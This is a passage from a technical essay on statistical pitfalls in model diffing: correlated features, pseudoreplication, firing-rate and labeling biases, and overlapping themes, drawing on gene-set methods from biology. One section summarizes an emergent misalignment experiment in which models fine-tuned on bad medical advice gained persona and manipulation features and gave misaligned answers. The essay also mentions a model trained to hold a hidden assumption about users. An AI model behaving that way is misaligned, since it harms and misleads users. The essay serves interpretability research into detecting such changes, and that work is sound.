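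Counts of changed features are less sensitive to weak correlation, because two correlated scores often fall on the same side of a cutoff anyway. If all pairs of the 120 features have a correlation of 0.05 and the cutoff admits 5 percent of unchanged features, the variance of the count rises by a factor of about 1.2 when both directions count as changes, and about 2.4 when only increases do. At a correlation of 0.3, the factor when both directions count is about 7. Real sets often contain clusters of strongly correlated features, which inflate the variance further. In Gatti and colleagues' data, the inflation was roughly proportional to the size of the set times its mean correlation.

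The correction can also hide real effects. *Recurrent functional misinterpretation of RNA-seq data caused by sample-specific gene length bias* applied CAMERA to seven data sets in which an ordinary test had found one true and one false gene set. CAMERA removed the false set in all seven but also missed the true set in two. The software therefore lets the user assume a fixed correlation, such as 0.01, which RDocumentation's *limma (version 3.28.14)* calls a useful compromise between strict error control and interpretable rankings. For the caution set, that choice would lower the p-value from 0.13 to 0.02, so convenience alone doesn't justify it. *Dietary Responses in the Diabetic Brain* ran the test with fixed correlations of 0.01 and 0.05 and with estimated correlations, which at least lets readers see how much the results depend on the assumption.

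### Why features change together

The correlation that matters is between the features' changes, not between their activations. Two features may be active on the same prompts while fine-tuning moves them independently. Still, there are several reasons to expect the changes in a theme to be correlated:

- The features respond to the same content. A prompt about explosives may activate features for danger, legal warnings and declining, and all of them will change more on that prompt than on a recipe.
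- A large dictionary splits one concept into fragments with similar directions, so a shift in the activations along one direction moves all the fragments.
- Fine-tuning may mostly move the activations in one or a few directions, as in the early layer that Chopra examined. Every feature that responds to such a direction will then change in step with the others.

Absorption instead lowers the mean correlation, and can make it negative, because one feature turns off when another turns on.

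Wu and Smyth estimate the VIF without computing the correlation between every pair of features. Adapted to prompts, their method subtracts each feature's average change, scales the remaining changes to a variance of 1, and adds up the scaled changes across the set for each prompt. The variance of these sums, divided by *m*, is the VIF. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error of an estimated correlation of 0.05 in the caution set would be about 0.003. In a biological experiment with eight samples, it would be about 0.03, so researchers who study models have much less reason to assume a value instead of estimating it.

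However, the estimate covers only variation between prompts. If all the caution features rise in one training run and fall in the next, researchers can't detect this change from a single run.

### When cells stood in for patients

Single-cell sequencing measures gene expression in thousands of cells from each patient or animal. Many studies compared the cells directly, as if 5,000 cells from three mice were 5,000 mice, which statisticians call pseudoreplication.

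*Confronting false discoveries in single-cell differential expression* (Squair, Gautier and colleagues, 2021) tested 14 methods on 18 data sets that also had a conventional measurement of the same kind of cells. The six best methods all combined the cells of each animal or person into one "pseudobulk" sample before testing. The advantage disappeared when the researchers combined random groups of cells instead, so it came from keeping each individual's cells separate, not merely from combining cells.

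They then split untreated samples at random into a "treatment" group and a "control" group. The methods that compared cells found hundreds of changed genes, which were enriched for hundreds of Gene Ontology terms. Neither group had been treated, so these apparent biological themes came from ordinary differences between individuals. In simulations, adding animals reduced the number of false discoveries, while adding cells increased it.

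The team also used a separate laboratory technique to check 19 genes from injured mouse spinal cords, six identified only by the pseudobulk method and 13 only by the cell-level method. The technique confirmed five of the six and three of the 13. These numbers are small, but they agree with the rest of the evidence.

Researchers have since debated whether statistical models that include both cells and individuals work better than pseudobulk. *A balanced measure shows superior performance of pseudobulk methods* (Murphy and Skene, 2022) and *Benchmarking methods for detecting differential states between conditions* both favor pseudobulk. Neither defends treating cells as independent, but the practice continues, sometimes with a warning. For example, *Redistribution of peripheral blood immune cell subsets and remodeling of intercellular communication*, a 2026 study of Behçet's disease, describes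 its cell-level results as a discovery screen and checks the main ones in other data sets with one sample per person.

### Tokens, prompts, training runs and dictionaries

In model diffing, the changes in a feature should be averaged over the tokens of each prompt, as in pseudobulk, so that each prompt contributes one value per feature. Treating tokens as independent observations, which is tempting because there are so many of them, overstates the significance of a change. Suppose 1,000 prompts have 300 tokens each, and the changes in a feature have an average correlation of 0.1 between tokens of the same prompt. The VIF formula, with tokens in place of features, gives 1 + 299 × 0.1 = 30.9. The 300,000 tokens are then equivalent to about 9,700 independent ones, and a *t* score of 10 calculated as if they were all independent should be 1.8.

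Prompts can be pseudoreplicates too. If a language model wrote 1,000 prompts by varying 20 templates, the templates are the safer unit.

| What would be new in a repeat | What the result can generalize to | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Similar features in the same two models, on the same prompts | Whether other prompts would give the same result |
| Tokens | More text from the same prompts | Whether other prompts would give the same result |
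| Prompts | The same two models on other prompts of this kind | Whether another training run would change the same theme |
| Fine-tuning runs | Other runs with the same data and method | Whether other data, methods or base models would do the same |
| Dictionaries | Other dictionaries trained in the same way | Whether other prompts or training runs would give the same result |

What counts as an independent observation depends on the claim. An auditor deciding whether to approve a particular model for release needs conclusions only about that model, so each prompt can count as an observation and one training run is enough. Biologists rarely need conclusions about one particular mouse. A researcher who writes that "training on medical advice reduces caution" is making a claim about a kind of training, and needs several runs.

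More prompts can't replace those runs. Suppose the change in a theme has a standard deviation of 0.5 between prompts, and its true average varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05. If each run uses different prompts, the standard errors are:

| Runs | Prompts per run | Standard error calculated from prompts alone | True standard error for new runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.052 |
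| 1 | 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.050 |
| 4 | 250 | 0.016 | 0.030 |

With 10,000 prompts and one run, an average change of 0.08 is 16 standard errors from zero if each prompt counts as an independent observation, but only 1.6 for a claim about new runs. For that claim, dividing 1,000 prompts among four runs gives a smaller true standard error than using 10,000 prompts on one run.

### Swapping labels and resampling prompts

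When both models have read the same text, the researcher can shuffle the model labels within each prompt:

1. Compute the change in every feature on every prompt, and then each theme's score.
2. For each prompt, toss a coin. If it lands heads, swap the base and fine-tuned models, which reverses the sign of every feature's change on that prompt.
3. Recompute the theme scores.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times, and count how often a shuffled score is at least as high as the real one.

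Suppose a theme's average changes on six prompts are 0.5, 0.3, 0.4, −0.1, 0.6 and 0.2, for a total of 1.9. There are 2⁶ = 64 ways to assign the signs. Only the observed assignment and the all-positive one give a total of 1.9 or more, so the one-sided p-value is 2/64, or about 0.03.

All of a prompt's features must switch sign together. This preserves the correlations between features, so the test needs no variance inflation factor (VIF). Switching each feature's sign separately would bring back the assumption that features are independent. Prompts from the same template should also switch together.

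The swap tests the null hypothesis of zero change, so with enough prompts it will reject that hypothesis for nearly every theme. It is most useful with few prompts, or as a check that a pipeline doesn't find themes in pure noise.

To estimate how large a change is, the researcher can resample whole prompts, a method called the bootstrap. The researcher draws 1,000 prompts from the original 1,000 with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each prompt's tokens and features stay together. The researcher then recomputes the scores and repeats the process. The middle 95 percent of the results gives an approximate confidence interval. The researcher can compute this interval for the theme's average change, or for its excess over the background or a control model, and compare it with a minimum effect chosen in advance.

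### Repeating the fine-tune and adding controls

Neither procedure creates new training runs. Repeating the fine-tune with new random seeds does, but all the repeats start from the same base model, so there is no group of independent base models to swap labels with. Control fine-tunes supply the second group. They should use harmless data but start from the same base model and match the number of steps, the format and, if possible, the subject matter. The researcher computes one theme score per run and shuffles the labels "harmful data" and "harmless data" among the runs.

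This requires a fair number of runs. With three runs of each kind, there are 20 ways to assign the labels, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 0.05. Four of each allow 70 assignments, for a minimum of 0.014, and seven of each allow 3,432, for a minimum of 0.0003. Biologists have the same problem. Caballé-Mestres and colleagues report that GSEA users with fewer than seven samples per group are advised to shuffle genes instead, which doesn't control the false positive rate when a set's genes are correlated. They recommend rotation tests, which replace the shuffles with random rotations of the residuals from a fitted statistical model. Rotation tests work with fewer samples but assume normally distributed data.

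A team with only two or three runs of each kind should show every run's score. Readers can then judge for themselves whether all the harmful runs score well above all the controls. Even one control is useful, because it can reveal that a theme also appears after harmless training.

### A model trained on bad medical advice

A 2025 experiment from the Anthropic Fellows Program shows what controls and repeats can add. It concerned emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behavior starts to behave badly in general. OpenAI researchers had linked this to "persona" features in GPT-4o. The fellowship researchers looked for similar features in two smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, after fine-tuning each on bad medical advice.

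The researchers gave the original and fine-tuned models the same medical questions and recorded the activations just before the answer began. They averaged the difference in activations between the models and computed its cosine with each of the 131,072 feature directions in a dictionary. For each of the 200 features with the highest cosines, they read the texts that activated it, had Claude label it and rate its relevance to misalignment, and measured how much steering with it changed the model's answers to 32 multiple-choice questions. They then selected ten features from one layer of each model. Llama's included features for an "evil persona" and psychological manipulation, and Qwen's included features for cruelty, fictional villains and sarcasm.

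The control was a model fine-tuned on good medical advice. Many of the selected features rose in that model too, though less than in the model trained on bad advice, which surprised the researchers. One tentative explanation is that the original chat model suppresses these features so strongly that any fine-tuning weakens that suppression slightly. Without the control, the whole increase would have looked like an effect of the bad advice.

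The original results came from one fine-tuning run per model. After a reader asked about this, the researchers fine-tuned both models with three seeds each:

| | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the top 200 for all three seeds | 145 | 158 |
| Selected misalignment features in the top 200 for all three seeds | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Selected misalignment features in the top 200 for at least two seeds | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

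A fixed cutoff at 200 makes small differences in rank look important, so they also checked how many of one seed's top 100 features were in another seed's top 200. Between 93 and 100 percent were, so the list as a whole is quite stable. In Qwen, the selected features were less stable, with half of them appearing for all three seeds, compared with 79 percent of the whole list. Ten features are too few to conclude much, but the difference is a reason to check the headline features separately from the rest.

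Agreement between seeds also can't show that the bad advice caused a change, because a feature that rises after any medical fine-tuning will appear for every seed. Testing whether the content of the data matters requires a comparison with the good-advice model, since varying the seed only accounts for randomness in training.

Finally, the researchers set the ten features from each fine-tuned model to zero in the one layer. They sampled 64 answers to each of eight general questions and had another model grade them. Misaligned answers became much less common but did not disappear, and the answers stayed coherent. This is good evidence that the features contribute to the behavior. But steering results had helped to select the features, so some effect was likely, and removing ten other features from the top 200 would be a useful comparison. The 512 answers per model also come from only eight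 questions, so the sample size for a claim about questions in general is closer to eight.

### Features that depend on the dictionary's seed

All these procedures keep the dictionary fixed, but training a dictionary also involves chance. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on the same activations from one layer of GPT-2, changing only the random starting values. They counted a feature as recurring in another dictionary if that dictionary had a feature whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own.

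On average, a feature recurred in about 75 percent of the other dictionaries. About 52 percent were stable, meaning they recurred in at least 95 percent of the dictionaries, and about 10 percent were unstable, meaning they recurred in at most 5 percent. Longer training reduced the unstable share, but it was still about 8 percent after 10 billion tokens.

The unstable features matter less than one would expect from their number. They were active on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 percent for stable features, and tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Removing them did little damage to the rebuilt activations or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones.

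Taken together, the unstable features of one dictionary occupy much the same region of activation space as those of another, so they are not simply noise. Each dictionary seems to divide that region differently. This supports scoring groups of features, because a theme could persist even when its individual features don't. It also gives another reason for correlation within sets, since many directions in a small region must overlap.

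*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports far less agreement. In Gemma and Llama models, only 1.1 to 3.9 percent of features had a match in a dictionary trained with another seed, at the same cosine cutoff of 0.7. A match also required each feature to be the other's nearest neighbor. This stricter rule probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because Gerasimov and colleagues found nearly the same matches when they allowed each feature only one partner. The models and dictionaries also differed, so a recurrence rate from one setup may not hold for another. Despite the few matches, the overall effects of pruning (removing some of a model's weights) were very consistent across seeds.

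A good label doesn't show that a feature is stable. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Few of the features were stable, but their automatic descriptions could still score well.

A direct check is to repeat the whole analysis with several dictionaries. *SALVE* (2025) did this when studying how robustly a network recognizes different classes. It trained ten autoencoders with different seeds, and each learned different features, but the differences between classes remained. For a model comparison, the researcher would label and group each dictionary's features by the same rules, without seeing the change scores, and then compare the theme scores across dictionaries. If "more caution" appears with only one dictionary out of five, it probably results from how that dictionary divided up the activations. The check should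 also vary the training text, because in the medical-advice experiment, dictionaries trained on general text brought up far fewer misalignment features than dictionaries trained on chats.

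## Correcting for features that are easier to detect or to label

A competitive test assumes that features in a theme unrelated to the fine-tuning are as likely to count as changed as any other features. But changes are much easier to detect in some features than in others, and some features are much easier to assign to a theme. Biologists encountered the detection problem when they moved from microarrays to sequencing.

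### Why sets of long genes look enriched

A sequencing machine reads short fragments of RNA, and software estimates each gene's expression from the number of fragments, or reads, that match it. Longer genes produce more reads at the same expression, so if one gene gets 100 reads, an equally expressed gene four times as long gets about 400. If a disease raises the expression of both by 30 percent, the counts become 130 and 520. The standard error of the difference between two counts is about the square root of their sum, so the increase is 2.0 standard errors for the short gene and 4.0 for the long one. Dividing the counts by gene length makes the two expression estimates comparable, but it doesn't make the short gene's estimate more precise.

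This wouldn't matter much if every gene set had the same mix of lengths. Young, Wakefield and colleagues (2010), in *Gene ontology analysis for RNA-seq*, checked 7,873 Gene Ontology categories and found many with unusually long or short genes. Their correction, GOseq, works as follows:

1. List the changed genes, using any method.
2. Mark each gene 1 if it is on the list and 0 if it isn't, and fit a smooth curve to these marks with gene length as the predictor. The curve may only rise. Its height at a gene's length is the gene's weight *w*, an estimate of how likely such a gene is to be detected.
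3. Draw a random list of the same size, choosing genes with probabilities that depend on their weights, and count how many fall in the set.
4. Repeat step 3 many times. The p-value is the share of random lists with at least as many members of the set as the real list.

Young and colleagues drew 200,000 random lists, which was slow, so GOseq also offers a shortcut based on the Wallenius distribution. This extends the hypergeometric distribution to cases where the set's genes are easier or harder to draw than the rest. It needs one additional number for each set:

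$$\text{odds}(S) = \frac{\text{mean of } w \text{ inside } S}{\text{mean of } w \text{ outside } S}$$

When the odds are 1, the result is the same as the ordinary over-representation test. The shortcut treats all genes in a set as equally detectable, so random draws are better when the weights vary widely.

In prostate cancer cells treated with a male hormone, the correction replaced 8 of the top 25 categories. "Membrane" fell from 16th to 702nd, and "translational elongation", whose genes are short, rose from 92nd to 8th. Young and colleagues then tested the correction on liver and kidney samples that another team had measured with both sequencing and microarrays, because microarrays don't favor long genes. The corrected categories agreed with the microarray results more often, but the evidence for an improvement was modest (p = 0.067).

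GOseq can also correct for a gene's total number of reads, which depends on expression as well as length. In the prostate data, only one category appeared in both the old and the new top ten after this correction. Young and colleagues treat length as a technical nuisance and recommend always correcting for it, but they let the user decide whether to correct for read count because high expression may be part of the biology. They also warn that GOseq removes any real tendency for long genes to change more.

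### When more probes mean more chances

Studies of DNA methylation, a chemical mark that can keep a gene switched off, have a related bias. Arrays measure methylation at hundreds of thousands of sites, and many studies counted a gene as changed if at least one of its sites had changed. Maksimovic, Oshlack and Phipson (2021), in *Gene set enrichment analysis for genome-wide DNA methylation data*, report that one common array has between 1 and 1,299 sites per gene, with a median of 15. If each site independently has a 5 percent chance of a false positive, a gene with one site has a 5 percent chance of being wrongly counted as changed, a gene with 15 sites has a 54 percent chance, and a gene with 1,299 sites is practically certain to be counted.

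*Gene-set analysis is severely biased when applied to genome-wide methylation data* (Geeleher, Hartnett and colleagues, 2013) showed the effect in studies of lung cancer and ulcerative colitis. Several gene sets that seemed enriched would also have seemed enriched in randomized data. Maksimovic and colleagues drew sites at random and found that the ordinary test reported too many categories, especially when they drew more than 500, while a weighted test like GOseq's kept false positives at the proper rate.

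They also found that some sites were counted several times. One site belongs to 22 overlapping genes, all in the same category of 129 genes, so a change at that site alone added 22 changed genes to the category. Their method divides a site's weight among its genes and caps each gene's count at one.

*ebGSEA* points out that the two biases have different causes. A longer gene gives a more reliable measurement, while more methylation sites give more chances of a hit without making any one measurement more reliable. Model features can have both problems, because a feature that fires often is like a long gene, and a concept that the dictionary has split into many fragments is like a gene with many methylation sites. Merging fragments and counting each concept once, as suggested earlier, can create a new bias if one changed fragment is enough for the concept to count. With a 5 percent false alarm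 rate per fragment and independent fragments, an unchanged concept with 2 fragments would count as changed 10 percent of the time, and one with 30 fragments 79 percent of the time. It is safer to average the fragments' changes on each prompt and test the average.

### One feature in 100 tokens, another in 100,000

A feature's firing rate is the share of tokens on which it is active. Suppose two models each write a million tokens, and we compare how often a formatting feature and a feature for threats fire in each model's text. The formatting feature fires on 1 token in 100, and the threat feature fires on 1 in 100,000.

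| | Formatting feature | Threat feature |
|---|---|---|
| Expected firings in the base model's text | 10,000 | 10 |
| *z* score if the feature fires 20 percent more often | 13.5 | 0.4 |
| Smallest increase that gives a *z* score of 3 | 4 percent | about 190 percent |
| Tokens per model needed for a 20 percent increase to give a *z* score of 3 | 50,000 | 50 million |

The list of changed features would include a 4 percent increase in bullet points but not a doubling of threats. These scores are calculated as if firings were independent, but firings cluster within responses, so the true scores are lower for both features.

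Giving both models the same text helps, but common features still score higher than rare ones. If the formatting feature gains 500 firings (5 percent) and the threat feature gains 10 (100 percent), with each extra firing on a different prompt, the formatting feature's *t* score is over 20 and the threat feature's is about 3.

Ranking features by the raw difference in firing rate is even more lopsided. A 20 percent increase in the formatting feature counts 100 times as much as a tripling of the threat feature. Ranking by the ratio of the two rates instead favors rare features, which often have extreme ratios by chance. If a feature is expected to fire 10 times in each model, it will still fire at least twice as often in the fine-tuned model as in the base model about 8 percent of the time.

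*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Its feature-based method reported more pipe and hyphen characters, while a method that used only a language model reported more tables. In a model trained on risky financial advice, a theme about harmful advice applied to only 17 of 500 test prompts (3.4 percent), but it pointed to the right model every time. The feature-based method found this theme despite the presence of more common features, but anyone who sorted the themes by frequency could easily have overlooked it.

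Training a crosscoder can add to the problem. In simulated data, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive features fired more often than other features when the crosscoder had 1,024 features for 700 true concepts, but the difference disappeared when it had 4,096 features for 450. So a feature may appear on the list of differences partly because the dictionary was too small.

### A frequency-matched test

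The remedy is GOseq with firing rate in place of gene length. A simple version divides the background into bands of similar firing rate and compares each theme with features from the same bands. Take the earlier background of 4,000 features, 400 of which changed:

| Firing rate | Features | Changed | Share changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 1,000 | 280 | 28 percent |
| Medium | 1,000 | 90 | 9 percent |
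| Rare | 2,000 | 30 | 1.5 percent |

An invented formatting theme has 32 common, 6 medium and 2 rare features, so we should expect 32 × 0.28 + 6 × 0.09 + 2 × 0.015 = 9.5 of its 40 features to change. An invented deception theme also has 40 features, but 2 are common, 8 are medium and 30 are rare, so the same calculation gives 1.7.

| Theme | Changed | Expected, ordinary test | p-value | Expected, matched test | p-value |
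|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 10 | 4 | 0.005 | 9.5 | 0.49 |
| Deception | 5 | 4 | 0.37 | 1.7 | 0.02 |

The ordinary test picks out formatting, while the matched test picks out deception, though the deception theme would still have to remain significant after correction for the number of themes. The researcher can get the matched p-values by simulation, shuffling the "changed" marks among the features within each band. Fitting a curve, as GOseq does, avoids the sharp edges between bands.

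The firing rates should come from the prompts used in the comparison, averaged over both models. Rates from web text would be wrong for a study where half the prompts ask for something dangerous.

For a full ranking without a cutoff, *methylGSA* offers a regression that also carries over:

$$\text{logit}\, \Pr(i \in S) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_i + \beta_2 c_i$$

In the original, $x_i$ measures the strength of the evidence that gene *i* changed, and $c_i$ accounts for its number of methylation sites. For a model, $x_i$ could be the size of the *t* score and $c_i$ the logarithm of the firing rate. A positive $\beta_1$ means the theme's features changed more than others with similar firing rates. The usual p-value for $\beta_1$ assumes independent features, so it has the same weakness as the over-representation test.

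Whether to correct depends on the question, as it does for read counts. A researcher who wants to know how a typical response has changed has good reason to give common features their full weight. One who is looking for unexpected changes in rare behavior should use the matched test. A self-contained test doesn't need the correction to avoid false positives, but it still has less power for rare themes because their features fire less often, and reweighting can't make up for the missing data.

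### What a high or low firing rate means

Features that fire very often reflect something in the model's activations, which is a reason to correct for them rather than take the simpler option of discarding them. Researchers have often suspected that such features are flaws of the dictionary. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested this on dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, defining a dense feature as one that fires on more than 10 percent of tokens. They removed the directions that the dense features occupy from the model's activations, and a new dictionary trained on what was left had far fewer dense features than the original. Removing the directions of an equal number of non-dense features didn't have this effect.

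Many of them track things that matter at every token, such as the position in a sentence, the part of speech, the first letter of the next word or the model's uncertainty about its prediction. A change in one of these features can be real and important. For example, an uncertainty feature may change if fine-tuning makes the model more confident. But few of them describe a behavior such as "more refusal", so it makes sense to put them in separate themes.

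Dense features also tend to come in pairs with opposite directions, one for each end of the same scale. A single shift along that scale can raise one feature and lower the other, so it may count as two changes.

Labels are especially unreliable for one group of dense features, which seem to track whatever the current text is about. One pair of these features appeared to distinguish facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model with such pairs and had a language model judge which of the two features the result resembled. The judge was unsure in about 2 to 5 percent of cases when given examples from the same text, but in 53 to 80 percent when given examples from other texts. A fixed label for such a feature would be wrong most of the time, no matter how often the feature fired.

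A low firing rate can mean that a concept is rare, or that the feature misses most cases of it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often features miss. For each feature, they showed a language model 15 passages that activated it, asked for ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages also activated it. Among the features they tested from a dictionary of about a million, 1,347 scored high for interpretability. Of these, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages, including 23 that fired on at most a fifth. Poor passages do not explain the misses, because human judges found 79 percent of the passages that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83 percent of those that did activate it.

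Firing rate barely predicted sensitivity (correlation −0.06). But the study left out features with fewer than 15 examples in two million tokens, so this result doesn't cover the rarest features, which are the hardest to detect. Average sensitivity was lower in wider dictionaries.

A feature that fires on only a fifth of the threats in a text provides a fifth of the data, which lowers its *t* score by a factor of about 2.2. Fine-tuning could also change a feature's sensitivity. If a threat feature fires twice as often in text that the fine-tuned model wrote, the model may be making more threats, or the feature may be detecting a larger share of them. Running the same set of known threats through both models can help separate these explanations.

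### Well-studied genes and well-labeled features

An enrichment test misses even a perfectly detected change if the gene belongs to no set, and annotations are very unevenly distributed across genes. *Gene annotation bias impedes biomedical research* (Haynes, Tomczak and Khatri, 2018) measures this with the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality, which is 0 when every gene has the same number of annotations. For human genes in the Gene Ontology, it rose from 0.25 in 2001 to 0.47 in 2017.

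They suspect that enrichment analysis is partly responsible. Researchers run it on a list of genes, study the genes it helps them interpret, and publish results that give those genes more annotations. In data on 104 diseases and other conditions, the number of publications linking a gene to a disease did not correlate with the evidence from gene expression (−0.003), but correlated weakly with the gene's number of annotations (0.11).

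The catalog also affects which themes a study can find. Tomczak, Mortensen and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretation of biological experiments changes with evolution of the Gene Ontology*, tested the same gene lists against Gene Ontology releases from different years. Biologists had known since 1981 that the body responds to influenza by producing interferon-gamma. But the term "response to interferon-gamma" didn't exist until 2008, and until 2011 it covered only 15 genes, two of which were among the 967 on the influenza list. By 2012 it covered 87 genes, and the influenza list was now enriched for it.

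Other evidence is more reassuring. Jacobson, Sedeño-Cortés and Pavlidis (2018), in *Monitoring changes in the Gene Ontology*, repeated the analysis of more than 2,500 published gene lists. For 53 percent, the old and new results were significantly similar, meaning more alike than 95 percent of results from unrelated lists, which is not a demanding standard. The average number of significant terms grew from 21 to 110. According to *A review on Gene Ontology evaluations*, an earlier study found results surprisingly stable when it counted similar terms as matches. It seems that a change of catalog often leaves the general subject of the results intact but alters the exact list of terms.

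Labels for features can go wrong in similar ways:

- **Vague labels.** Phan, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *A longitudinal analysis of function annotations of the human proteome*, found that 36 percent of the proteins they studied had "protein binding" as their only molecular function. This carries 0.15 bits of information, about as much as a label that fits 90 percent of all proteins. "Common words in formal text" is no better as a label for a feature. Tian, Tian and Hu even found that adding automatic descriptions to their prompts made the generated passages less likely to activate the feature, probably because some descriptions were too general.
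- **Prompts that favor safety.** A language model that has instructions to look for safety topics will find more of them. Suppose it labels 8 percent of the 400 changed features as safety-related, and a neutral prompt did the same for 5 percent of the other 3,600. The safety theme then has a p-value of about 0.01, even if the two groups have exactly the same content. Labeling the whole dictionary with one prompt, before scoring, prevents this.
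- **Catch-all classes.** If a fine-tuning changes something that nobody thought to make a category for, the change will end up in a class like Chopra's "collateral", much as the response to interferon-gamma had no term of its own in 2007. A catch-all with many changed features is a reason to read those features, not a finding about side effects.

Rare features are also more likely to have both a low change score and a poor label. If a feature fired ten times, for example, the labeling model has at most ten passages to work from.

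### Themes that the prompts never evoke

The choice of prompts also affects what researchers can detect. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* tested two methods on a copy of Gemma 2 9B trained to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. Neither method found this assumption. Both used responses to 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and few of those prompts were likely to elicit a response that revealed it. The methods instead reported shorter and less detailed answers, which were real side effects of the training.

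As calculated earlier, a feature has to fire on at least nine prompts to pass a cutoff of 3. If only one prompt in 1,000 evokes a theme, a researcher needs about 14,400 prompts for a 95 percent chance of getting nine that do. Writing a few hundred prompts for the theme takes much less work, but the researcher has to have thought of the theme first. Those prompts also raise the firing rates of the theme's features, so they need a separate comparison with its own background.

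Some changes show up even in unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) averaged the difference between two models' activations over the first few tokens of random text. Adding this difference to the fine-tuned model's activations made the model write text similar to its fine-tuning data. This method takes little compute and can reveal the subject of a narrow fine-tuning, but there is less reason to expect it to work for broader training. The difference also may not show up in individual features, since the quirks in *The Model Organism Lottery* stayed below the noise floor on generic prompts.

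### Plots that reveal the bias

A few plots can show whether these biases are present before anyone interprets the themes. For the most useful one, Young and colleagues sorted the genes by length, divided them into groups of 300 and plotted the share of each group that had changed. Software for methylation data can draw a similar plot, as *A cross-package Bioconductor workflow for analysing methylation array data* demonstrates.

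| Plot | Without the bias | With the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Share of features that changed, by firing rate | Roughly flat | Rises toward common features |
| Median firing rate of each theme | Similar for all themes | Widely spread, so some themes have an advantage |
| Each theme's change in rank after the correction, by its median firing rate | Scattered around zero | Rare themes move up and common ones move down |
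| Size of each theme with the original label prompt and with a neutral one | Points near the diagonal | Safety themes are larger with the original prompt |
| Number of prompts on which any feature in the theme fired | Well above nine for every theme | Close to zero for some themes |

A rising line in the first plot could also mean that fine-tuning changed common features more. To check, the researcher can randomly discard text for the common features until they fire as few times as the rare ones, then score them again. For the formatting feature in the earlier example, this means keeping one token in 1,000. If the common features now pass the cutoff no more often than the rare ones, the line rose because common features are easier to detect. If they still pass more often, part of the trend is real, and a frequency-matched test would remove it along with the bias.

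## Merging overlapping sets and naming the themes

Enrichment analysis usually returns more significant sets than there are underlying changes. Because Gene Ontology terms are nested, one group of changed genes can make a chain of terms significant. Ramlow, Scholtes and colleagues (2026) note in *Ontologizer 3* that testing terms one at a time therefore tends to return many correlated terms and leaves the user to pick the relevant ones. Feature sets overlap too, because a feature labeled "declines to give legal advice" fits several categories.

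Take an invented comparison with the usual background of 4,000 features, 400 of which changed. Refusal shares 12 features with legal disclaimers and 16 with harm topics:

| Theme | Features | Changed | Expected | p-value | Changed, without refusal's features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 40 | 28 | 4 | practically 0 | – |
| Legal disclaimers | 30 | 11 | 3 | 0.00008 | 2 of 18 |
| Harm topics | 60 | 15 | 6 | 0.0006 | 4 of 44 |

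All three themes would remain significant after correction for 50 tests. But the results for legal disclaimers and harm topics come from the features they share with refusal, because their other features changed at about the background rate of 10 percent.

### Using a hierarchy to remove duplicates

Alexa, Rahnenführer and Lengauer (2006), in *Improved scoring of functional groups from gene expression data*, proposed methods that use the structure of the Gene Ontology. The software package topGO implements them. One method, elimination, tests the narrowest sets first and removes the members of each significant set from all the broader sets above it. A broader set can then be significant only because of its remaining members. A gentler method, weighting, compares a set with the sets directly below it and gives the shared members less weight in whichever set is less significant.

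Suppose the three themes sit under a broader theme, "safety", which consists of exactly their 102 features, 34 of them changed. With elimination, the three narrow themes would test as significant, and removing their features would leave safety with none. The redundant safety theme would drop off the list, but all three narrow themes would stay, because elimination only handles sets nested inside other sets, not sets that partly overlap.

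In *An Improved Statistic for Detecting Over-Represented Gene Ontology Annotations in Gene Sets*, Grossmann, Bauer and colleagues introduced the parent-child test, which compares each set with its parent instead of the whole background. In the example, the hypergeometric formula would use 102 features and 34 changes instead of 4,000 and 400. By chance, the legal disclaimers set would then have 10 changed features, and it has 11 (p ≈ 0.4). The harm topics set would have 20 and has 15. The refusal set would have about 13 and has 28, so only refusal stands out. This is the right answer, but it depends on someone having put the three themes under the same parent, and few feature catalogs have a hierarchy that reliable.

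### Choosing sets that jointly explain the list

Model-based gene set analysis (MGSA) doesn't need a hierarchy. Bauer, Gagneur and Robinson (2010), in *GOing Bayesian*, introduced it as a way to look for a small number of sets that together account for the changed genes. Each set is either on or off. If a set is on, all its members should have changed, apart from errors. For any combination of sets, the probability of the observed list is

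$$P(O \mid T) = \alpha^{n_{10}}(1-\alpha)^{n_{00}}\,\beta^{n_{01}}(1-\beta)^{n_{11}}$$

Here α is the probability that a feature outside every active set is on the list, and β is the probability that a feature in an active set is not on the list. The first index of each count *n* is 1 if the counted features are on the list, and the second is 1 if they belong to an active set. Each set has a small prior probability *p* of being active, which penalizes explanations with many active sets.

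For the three themes, let α = 0.1, β = 0.3 and *p* = 0.05, and suppose all other sets are off. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Start with every set off and call the score of that combination 1.
2. Switch on a set. Each changed feature it newly covers multiplies the score by 0.7/0.1 = 7.
3. Each unchanged feature it newly covers multiplies the score by 0.3/0.9 = 1/3.
4. The set itself multiplies the score by 0.05/0.95 = 1/19.
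5. Repeat for all eight combinations, counting shared features only once.

| Sets switched on | Changed features covered | Unchanged features covered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 28 | 12 | 5 × 10¹⁶ |
| Refusal and legal disclaimers | 30 | 28 | 3 × 10⁹ |
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Refusal and harm topics | 32 | 52 | 0.5 |
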